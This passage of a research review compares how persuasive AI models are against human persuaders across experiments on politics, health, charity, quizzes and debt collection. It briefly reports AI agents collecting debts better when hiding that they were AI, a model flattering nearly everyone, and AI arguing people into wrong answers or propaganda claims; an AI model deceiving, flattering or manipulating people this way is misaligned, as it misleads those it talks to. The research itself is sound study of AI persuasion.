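| Vaccination messages | CDC | – | Published posts | Static text | GPT-3 | Win without labels, mainly on ratings |
| Health stories | Writers for earlier research | – | Finished stories | Static text | GPT-4 | No clear difference |
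| Live debates | Unselected participants | None | 3 to 4 minutes per stage | Text chat | GPT-4 | Win with personal data; no clear difference without |
| Quiz | Unselected participants | £10 for the top 50 | None | Text chat | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Win |
| Teacher's video | A teacher | – | Video that had worked before | Chat against video | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About equal |
| Campaign ads | Makers of real ads | – | Finished ads | Chat against video | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Narrow loss |
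| Donation posts | Graduate students | None | Web searches allowed | Static text | GPT-4.5 | Win |
| Donation posts | Laypeople | $10 for each of the top ten posts | Web searches allowed | Static text | GPT-4.5 | Win |
| Political conversations | Random laypeople | £10 for the top tenth | None | Text chat | Several, 2024–2026 | Win |
| Political conversations | Tournament winners | Up to £1,000, plus a bonus per conversation | 4 days, 13 practice chats | Text chat | Several, 2024–2026 | Win |
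| Political conversations | Elite debaters | Up to £1,000, plus a bonus per conversation | 21 days, 5 practice chats | Text chat | Several, 2024–2026 | Win |
| Political conversations | Coached debaters | Up to £1,000, plus a bonus per conversation | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | Text chat | Several, 2024–2026 | Win at full speed; about equal when brief and slow |
| Political conversations | Canvassers | Up to £1,000 | 7 days | Text chat | Several, 2024–2026 | Win |
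| Donation conversations | Canvassers | Up to £1,000 | Their firm had raised money for the charity | Text chat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Win |

Most of AI's wins came in text chats, where people had to write every message on the spot. Against finished articles, stories and videos, AI was mostly about as persuasive or slightly less so. But the finished material was also compared with older models, so the table can't show whether AI did worse because the material was finished or because the models were older.

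### An average person, the best people or the current method

To find out whether AI is more persuasive than an average person, researchers need ordinary people with a reason to try. Schoenegger and colleagues argue that unmotivated human persuaders can make AI look better than it is, so they paid persuaders for success in their quiz. People also try to persuade others without pay because they care about an issue, as someone might when arguing about immigration with a colleague. Bai and colleagues came closer to that situation by accepting only writers who supported the policy.

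To test AI against the most persuasive people, researchers have to select those people by results. Hackenburg and colleagues did this directly by running a tournament that measured how far each contestant changed recipients' views. Debating titles are less direct evidence of this skill, because debaters win them by impressing judges with speeches rather than by changing a stranger's mind in a chat. That may be why the debaters did only slightly better than the tournament winners. Nobody has ranked the world's most persuasive people, so researchers can only test AI against the best they managed to recruit.

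A campaign or charity deciding whether to use AI needs to know how AI messages compare with the ones it uses now, however good or bad those are. Caffier and colleagues defend their choice of writers in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* on these grounds. They didn't test specialist fundraising writers, but they expect volunteers, researchers and office staff to keep writing many of the appeals that charities post. Bai and colleagues similarly suggest that campaigns with little money may use AI messages the most. Those campaigns need to know whether AI messages are more persuasive than a volunteer's.

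Some experiments compare AI with no persuader. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* describes a trial with 2,671 parents of schoolgirls in China. Parents in half of the school classes got a chatbot for two weeks, and the rest got the usual care. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the usual-care group. This is good evidence that the chatbot was useful, but not that it was more persuasive than a doctor. Parents with the chatbot were also more likely to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49.1% against 17.6%), so doctors and nurses may have done some of the persuading.

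The same model can do well on one of these tests and less well on another. In December 2024, Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet about as persuasive as the teacher's video. Two months later, the same version of Claude clearly beat the paid laypeople in the quiz. The difference in results can't be due to the model, though it could be due to the tasks as well as the opponents.

### How much of AI's lead comes from weak opponents

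Several of the human persuaders were easy to beat, or at least weren't trying to win. The participants in the live debates had no bonus, the people who chatted in Hebrew weren't trying to persuade anyone, and most of the CDC's posts didn't urge readers to get vaccinated. Beating such opponents is little evidence that an AI would do well against capable people who want to win, and tying with them is even less.

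The political conversations give the best estimate of how much a stronger opponent matters, because the policies and the format stayed the same. AI's lead fell by half, from 8.2 points over random laypeople to 4.1 over coached debaters. Among recipients who had initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

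It's unclear which change in the opponents mattered most, since their pay, selection and preparation all improved together. Tournament winners earned about £86 each in bonuses for their conversations, the debaters about £159, and the coached debaters about £267. None of the experiments in the table randomly varied pay.

The canvassers are a less demanding test than their pay of £140 an hour suggests. They had no bonus for each conversation and no practice conversations on the platform, so they may have been less persuasive partly because they were unfamiliar with typed chats.

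In other experiments, researchers gave the human side an advantage by choosing material that had already proved persuasive, such as the teacher's video and the human messages in the test of 24 models. Chen and colleagues based Claude's prompt on training materials for canvassers and ran four pilot studies, but they judged the prompts by reading the conversations, not by measuring whether anyone changed their mind.

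Selection can also favor the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models the strategy that had worked best in an earlier experiment, while the debaters got no feedback on their persuasiveness until the coaching. Coaching improved the debaters' results by only about a point, so this difference probably explains little of the AI's lead. Before comparing GPT-5 with people, Jones and colleagues dropped six questions on which the AI had most often conceded to the recipient. They don't describe a similar selection for the human persuaders, so their estimate of GPT-5's lead may be somewhat too high.

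### Newer models met stronger people

GPT-3 matched laypeople in 2022, and by 2026 newer models were beating champion debaters. These results alone don't show that progress was steady, because researchers changed the opponents as well as the models. In the political conversations, replacing random laypeople with debaters lowered AI's lead by 3.6 points, as large as the effect of GPT-3's messages on views of the smoking ban. If researchers had tested each new model against stronger people, AI's measured lead could have shrunk even while the models improved.

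Changes in format may also exaggerate AI's progress. The early experiments mostly used static messages, while the largest recent ones used conversations, in which AI can write much more than a person. Even among comparisons with unselected laypeople, the format varied from policy messages to debates, a quiz and political chats. This could account for part of AI's move from a tie to a clear lead over these opponents.

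A cleaner test would compare different models against the same human messages. Bai and colleagues have published all their messages, so researchers could show new readers the 50 human messages on the smoking ban, alongside messages by GPT-3 and a current model. Opinions on smoking may have changed since 2022, but random assignment would keep the comparison valid.

### Should AI have to write like a person?

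When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits can reasonably be seen either as making the comparison fair or as artificially handicapping the AI.

The argument for the limits is that they make the experiment a better test of argument quality. A persuader who writes five times as many words can win with weaker arguments because one of them happens to suit the recipient. The limits were also not harsh by human standards. The constrained AI averaged 55 words per message and took 92 seconds, while the coached debaters averaged 59 words and took 110 seconds. Under these conditions, the debaters' messages were as good as the AI's.

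Even the constrained AI seems to have been much more persuasive than ordinary people. It had about the same effect as the coached debaters, 9.7 points, compared with 4.7 points for random laypeople in the first experiment. Comparing across experiments is less reliable than comparing within one, but both used the same policies and the same kind of control group. The 5-point gap suggests that AI doesn't need long, instant messages to be more persuasive than an average person.

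The argument against the limits is that speed and length are among the advantages of using AI. A campaign doesn't have to make its chatbot wait 92 seconds, and voters don't care how long a good answer took to write. The full-speed version is usually the right one to test if the goal is to predict AI's effects in practice.

Length is more complicated than speed because the medium may limit it. Few voters would read a text message of 294 words, the full-speed AI's average, and the donation posts had a limit of 280 characters. An AI that writes short messages and answers at once may be the most realistic opponent for someone who sends campaign texts, but the experiment with the debaters didn't include one.

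The AI also wrote briefly in several earlier experiments. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, Claude typically wrote 258 words in five messages, or about 50 words per message, which is as short as the constrained AI's messages. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences per stage. Some of the early ties between AI and humans may reflect the researchers' instructions as much as the model's ability. More words might not have helped, though, since the wordier chatbots of August 2025 did no better than Claude 3.7 on in-state tuition.

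### What held the humans back

The human persuaders also faced limits, such as the ban on pasting. Without it, a debater with three weeks to prepare could have written a detailed answer to every common objection and pasted each one in a second. This might have removed much of AI's advantage in speed and length, but it would have made the messages less responsive to the recipient.

Typing is an even greater handicap for people who are trained to speak. The coached debaters produced 59 words in 110 seconds, or about 32 words a minute. At an ordinary speaking rate of around 150 words a minute, they could have said about 275 words, nearly as many as the AI wrote in an average message. A talking AI can't speak much faster than a person and still be easy to follow. If AI wins mainly because it provides more information, its lead should be smaller in a spoken conversation.

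Warmth and rapport might also make people more persuasive in speech, but the evidence for this is weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. In their own experiments, persuaders said they relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of the human conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. But it's hard to listen warmly in typed messages, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit in person.

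People often held several conversations in a row, so the researchers also checked whether fatigue made them less persuasive, and found no decline. The longer wait for a human partner didn't change AI's lead either.

### A chatbot against a video

The tie between Claude and the teacher's video depends partly on their different formats. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a static message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The conversation format therefore accounted for 29% of GPT-4o's conversational effect (0.41/1.41) and 34% of GPT-4.5's (0.52/1.52).

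If the same were true of Claude, its effect of 0.363 points on a five-point scale would have been only about 0.24 to 0.26 in a static message, well below the 0.349 points of the teacher's video. Claude may therefore have been less persuasive than the teacher but helped by a better format. But the face, voice and real person's experience in the video may have helped the teacher in the same way. To separate the effect of the persuader from that of the format, researchers would also need to put the teacher in the chat and show other recipients a video scripted by Claude.

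### Debt collectors and salespeople

Some of the evidence least favorable to AI comes from phone calls to borrowers who were late with a payment. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. Much of the gap closed when people took over the calls six days after the missed payment. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later payments.

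Repaying a loan is a much bigger sacrifice than changing a survey answer or giving away part of a £1 bonus. Borrowers may also find it easier to ignore a machine than to break a promise to a person. The paper dates from March 2025, so it can't show how well the voice systems of late 2026 would do.

By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two field experiments with a loan collection service in which AI agents outperformed human workers by 49% to 94%. This happened only when the agents didn't disclose that they were AI and displayed emotion that suited the situation. These figures describe the AI at its best, so they don't show that it would collect more overall. Together, the two papers suggest that AI's success in debt collection depends heavily on the system and how the lender uses it.

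Even within a single sales experiment, the result has depended on which workers the AI was compared with. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a paper on AI sales agents, describes a 2019 field experiment in which chatbots offered customers loan renewals. The bots were as effective as proficient workers and four times as effective as inexperienced ones. When the bots revealed early on that they were machines, purchases fell by about 80%. The experiment predates modern language models, but its lesson about opponents still applies, because a company that tested its chatbot only against new employees would have concluded that it was far better than people.

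The same paper describes a newer test in which the best of 15 language models matched junior to intermediate salespeople in Chinese, but not experts. The customers were simulated and an AI did part of the scoring, so this is weak evidence about real buyers.

### Friends, doctors and politicians

The live experiments paired strangers, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that a text message can be unusually effective when the sender and recipient have a relationship. A friend, for instance, knows which objections to expect. Researchers could test this by asking each recipient to bring a friend, then randomly assigning the recipient to discuss a policy with either the friend or an AI.

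Doctors have both expertise and their patients' trust. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* compared a chatbot with doctors who talked to patients before a CT scan. The paper points out that doctors can reassure patients through eye contact and notice when they are confused. But these doctors were only explaining the scan. A test of persuasion would have to compare doctors and AI on a task like convincing hesitant patients to get vaccinated.

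Politicians and negotiators are also missing from these experiments. A politician's supporters may accept an argument because of who makes it, but a blinded text chat hides the writer's identity. Negotiators can offer something in return for agreement, so their success depends on more than argument.

Researchers have begun to study spoken persuasion by AI, but not always with a human opponent. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The model flattered or accommodated nearly everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions. All three groups of participants talked to an AI, so the experiment can't show whether speaking aloud helps human persuaders more than it helps AI.

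### People who use AI themselves

In the live debates, the quiz and the political conversations, researchers tried to keep people from using AI, because otherwise the experiments might have compared AI with itself. But a real canvasser or fundraiser can ask a model for facts or a draft reply, so the alternative to an AI persuader will often be a person with AI help.

The coached debaters came closest to writing with the AI's help. They studied what it would have written in their earlier conversations, but they had to write their new messages alone. With AI drafts on the screen, they could have matched the AI's length and speed while still deciding what to send. Beating the AI under those conditions would have shown that their judgment added something, while a tie would have suggested that a campaign could use the AI alone and save their wages.

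People and AI can also take turns. In debt collection, AI made the cheap first calls and people handled the borrowers who still didn't pay. A lender would have to weigh the wages it saved against the lasting loss in repayments from borrowers the AI called first.

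## Differences between issues and subject areas

GPT-3's messages did better than the CDC's vaccination posts, GPT-3.5 roughly tied with lay writers on gun policy, and Claude clearly beat professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. AI's larger advantage on health and charity than on politics may have come from other differences between the experiments. Most of the CDC's posts didn't urge anyone to get vaccinated, and Claude was a much newer model that could hold a conversation. To measure the effect of the subject, researchers have to compare several issues within one experiment, with the same models, format and kind of human opponent.

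No experiment has made a like-for-like comparison of AI's advantage over people on subjects as different as a vaccine and a tax. The closest available comparison is between two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues that used canvassers from the same firm. AI was 1.9 times as persuasive as the canvassers on political attitudes and more than three times as effective at raising donations. But the experiments used different measures, models and prompts, so the larger ratio doesn't show that AI's advantage is greater for charity than for politics.

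### Ten British policies

In the political conversations with laypeople and debaters, AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans on all ten policies. Its lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points on the 0–100 scale. The paper's main text doesn't name the policies with the smallest and largest leads.

Some of that spread is due to chance. A lead of 3.0 points can be significant only if its standard error is about 1.5 points or less. If the other nine leads had similar standard errors, the ten measured leads would typically span 4.6 points even if AI's true lead were the same on every policy. They actually spanned 6.6 points, so AI's lead probably varies between policies, but by less than the observed threefold range.

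The debaters had picked policies that suited them, so AI's lead might be larger on policies that people find hard to defend. It might instead be smaller, because AI would also have fewer good arguments for those policies.

### A difficult topic or a weak text?

Goldstein and colleagues compared GPT-3's articles with real propaganda on six topics. Besides the claims about Syrian oil and the border wall, the articles asserted that:

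- most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians
- sanctions on Iran and Russia had helped the United States control European businesses and governments
- the United States had faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack
- Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria

For most topics, each of the three GPT-3 articles was about as persuasive as the original. The paper reports three that did significantly worse, one about Syrian oil and two about the wall. GPT-3 wrote all three oil articles from the same prompt, and they were compared with the same original, so the poor result for one suggests a problem with that article rather than with the topic. The wall may have been a harder topic for GPT-3, but three articles are too few to tell.

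An experiment with only one text per topic can't show whether a difference between topics comes from the topics themselves or from the particular texts. The same problem arises when the human writers suit some topics better than others, as when Democratic consultants had to argue for right-leaning positions. Results from live conversations depend less on any single text. In the first two political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people held about 420 conversations on each policy, so one weak conversation could not decide the result.

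Bai and colleagues compared 50 human messages with 50 AI messages on each of two policies, a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban. AI's advantage was 0.8 points higher on the smoking ban, with a 95% interval from about −1.4 to 3.0, so there is no clear sign that it depended on the policy. The other four policies in the study had no human messages, and on the weapons ban the human messages did slightly better than the AI ones. An article by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI nevertheless describes the AI messages as at least as persuasive as the human ones "across all topics".

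### Facts, forecasts, conspiracies and money

The quiz covered a wider range of subjects, but human persuaders took part in only three of its five question types: trivia, questions with an invented wrong answer, and forecasts. In the 2026 version of the quiz paper, Liu and colleagues report that Claude's lead in compliance was 7.6 percentage points overall and 7.8 without the forecasts. About a third of the questions were forecasts, so Claude's lead on those was roughly

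3 × 7.61 − 2 × 7.84 = 7.2 points.

Repeating the calculation separately for right and wrong answers and averaging the two results gives just under 5 points. Each recipient answered only three or four forecasting questions, so the margin of error is about 4 points. The results therefore don't show that Claude's lead differed between facts and forecasts.

The effects of persuasion on accuracy did differ between the factual questions and the full quiz. On the factual questions alone, Claude raised accuracy by about 14 points when it argued for the right answer, and the human persuaders raised it by about 8. When they argued for the wrong answer, Claude lowered accuracy by about 19 points and the humans by about 9. All of these effects except the humans' 8-point gain were clearly larger than in the full quiz.

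One reason is that "truthful" persuaders had only the recent trend to guide them on forecasts, and the trend turned out to be right on 14 of the 18. Suppose a persuader convinces 9 more people in every hundred to choose the trend's answer on each forecast. Accuracy rises by 9 percentage points on 14 questions and falls by 9 on the other four, for an average gain of only 5 points. A persuader can therefore be as convincing about forecasts as about facts and still raise or lower accuracy less.

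The questions about conspiracy theories and finance appeared only in the second experiment, with DeepSeek. Some of the conspiracies were real, such as tobacco companies hiding evidence that smoking kills, and others were false, such as a staged moon landing. The finance questions included whether index funds had beaten the average managed fund. Across these and the two factual question types, people working alone got 75.3% right. DeepSeek raised this to 83.6% when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for the wrong ones. The results don't show whether a human persuader would have done better or worse than DeepSeek on the conspiracy or finance questions.

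### Room to change

Recipients' initial attitude to a policy is the best-supported explanation for why AI's lead varies. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics of recipients and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that only initial attitude and knowledge of the issue significantly changed AI's lead. The lead was 8.7 points for recipients at the 25th percentile of initial support and 3.7 points for those at the 75th.

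The researchers point out that people who already agree have less room to move, which may explain part of this difference. It could even explain nearly all of it. Suppose AI moves everyone a quarter of the way from their current position to full agreement, and a human moves them an eighth of the way:

| Starting opinion | Room left | AI effect | Human effect | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
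| 30 | 70 | 17.5 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 70 | 30 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

These starting opinions and effects are invented, but the resulting leads are almost the same as the real ones. In this example, AI is twice as persuasive as the human with both recipients, so it is not especially good at persuading opponents.

If differences between issues arise because people have more room to change their minds on some than on others, the better persuader's lead should be larger where there is more room, whether that persuader is AI or human. Chen and colleagues' comparison of Claude with campaign ads allows a small test of this, because the ad was more persuasive on one of the three issues. The table shows support for the advocated position on a scale from 1 to 5 and the AI advantage in points on that scale. Asterisks mark significant differences.

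| Position | Average support beforehand | Length of ad | AI advantage, everyone | AI advantage, initial opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 2.0 | 30 seconds | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| For in-state tuition | 2.6 | 43 seconds | −0.033 | −0.031 |
| For transgender restroom access | 3.2 | 60 seconds | −0.131* | −0.215* |

On restroom access, the ad's lead was 0.131 points among all recipients and 0.215 among those who had opposed the policy. That fits the explanation, although the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. The ad led by only 1.8 percentage points in the share of opponents who ended up agreeing, and that lead was not statistically significant.

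Prior agreement can't explain why the ad was more persuasive on restroom access. When people already agree, both persuaders have less effect and the gap between them shrinks, but the weaker one doesn't overtake the stronger. The ad's length may have helped, since at 60 seconds it was twice as long as the minimum wage ad. It may also have been a better ad. The experiment used only one ad per issue, so it can't separate these explanations from the effect of the issue itself.

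Claude's instructions also differed between issues. In the first experiment, the prompt about tuition gave Claude answers to three common objections, including the claim that cheaper tuition would encourage illegal border crossings. Chen and colleagues used similar prompts in the second experiment but wrote one for each issue. If they wrote better answers for some issues than for others, this could have affected Claude's results.

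How strongly people hold an opinion may matter separately from which side they are on. Salvi and colleagues varied the strength of opinion on their debate topics, but the results were too imprecise to show whether it affected GPT-4's advantage over humans.

### What people already know

In the political conversations, AI's lead was 7.0 points among recipients who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This makes sense if AI persuades mainly by supplying information, because a fact is more likely to change someone's mind if it is new to them. But the difference is modest, and knowledge may not be the cause, because people who know more about an issue also differ in other ways, such as how often they have argued about it.

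Some of the quiz questions were much better known than others. Liu and colleagues also checked whether Claude's lead depended on how many people working alone had answered a question correctly. Across the 42 questions that were neither very easy nor very hard, they found no significant relationship, whether Claude argued for the right answer or the wrong one.

Prior knowledge may still matter. For a question that half of people could answer alone, the odds of complying were about 50% higher with Claude than with a human persuader. For one that 90% could answer, a rough calculation puts the difference anywhere from 5% to 100%. The political conversations also compared better- and worse-informed people, whereas the quiz compared better- and lesser-known facts. A recipient can know a quiz answer but too little about the subject to judge Claude's argument.

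### Issues with more facts to cite

If AI's advantage comes from producing many checkable claims, it should be larger on issues where there are more such claims to make. People debating the state pension age can cite life expectancy, tax revenue and the experience of other countries. Whether to keep the monarchy depends more on what people value, although its cost and the tourism income it brings in are factual questions.

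The evidence for this is weak. Claude did best relative to the ads on the minimum wage, where economic figures are plentiful, and worst on restroom access, which is more about fairness and identity. But ranking the three issues by initial support or by ad length gives the same order, so the pattern supports all of these explanations equally. In the quiz, Claude's lead was slightly larger on facts than on forecasts, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

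The idea that AI has a larger advantage on fact-heavy issues is still a conjecture. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conditions with more claims had larger persuasive effects, but those conditions differed in the persuader, not the issue. They could test the idea by counting the claims AI and the humans made on each of the ten policies and checking whether AI's lead was largest where its claims most outnumbered the humans', though ten policies would be a small sample.

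### Party loyalty

Party loyalty affects how easily people change their minds, but there is little evidence that it affects whether AI or a human persuades them more. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, strong Republicans moved much less than strong Democrats whether they read AI or human messages. Goldstein and colleagues found no substantial differences by party or ideology in the effects of either GPT-3's articles or the original propaganda. Hackenburg and colleagues tested political and other characteristics in the political conversations, and only initial attitude and knowledge significantly changed AI's advantage.

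These results come mostly from issues that have little to do with party loyalty. Few Americans see their view on medical supplies in Syria as part of being a Democrat or a Republican, and in Britain assisted suicide divides people within parties as well as between them. The experiments also asked about policies and factual claims, not about which candidate to vote for. Party loyalty might make people harder to persuade about candidates, perhaps for human persuaders as much as for AI.

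### Mostly Americans and Britons, mostly in English

Nearly all the experiments that measured changes in opinion took place in English with Americans or Britons. The main exception is Havin and Kleinman's comparison in Hebrew, which was too small to show whether AI is also more persuasive than humans in other languages.

AI's lead over humans could be smaller in a language with less text for a model to learn from, especially on local issues that its speakers know well. It could be larger where recipients have had less practice at spotting AI writing. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Those countries would be good places to repeat the experiments on political conversations, with local canvassers and in the languages voters use with one another.
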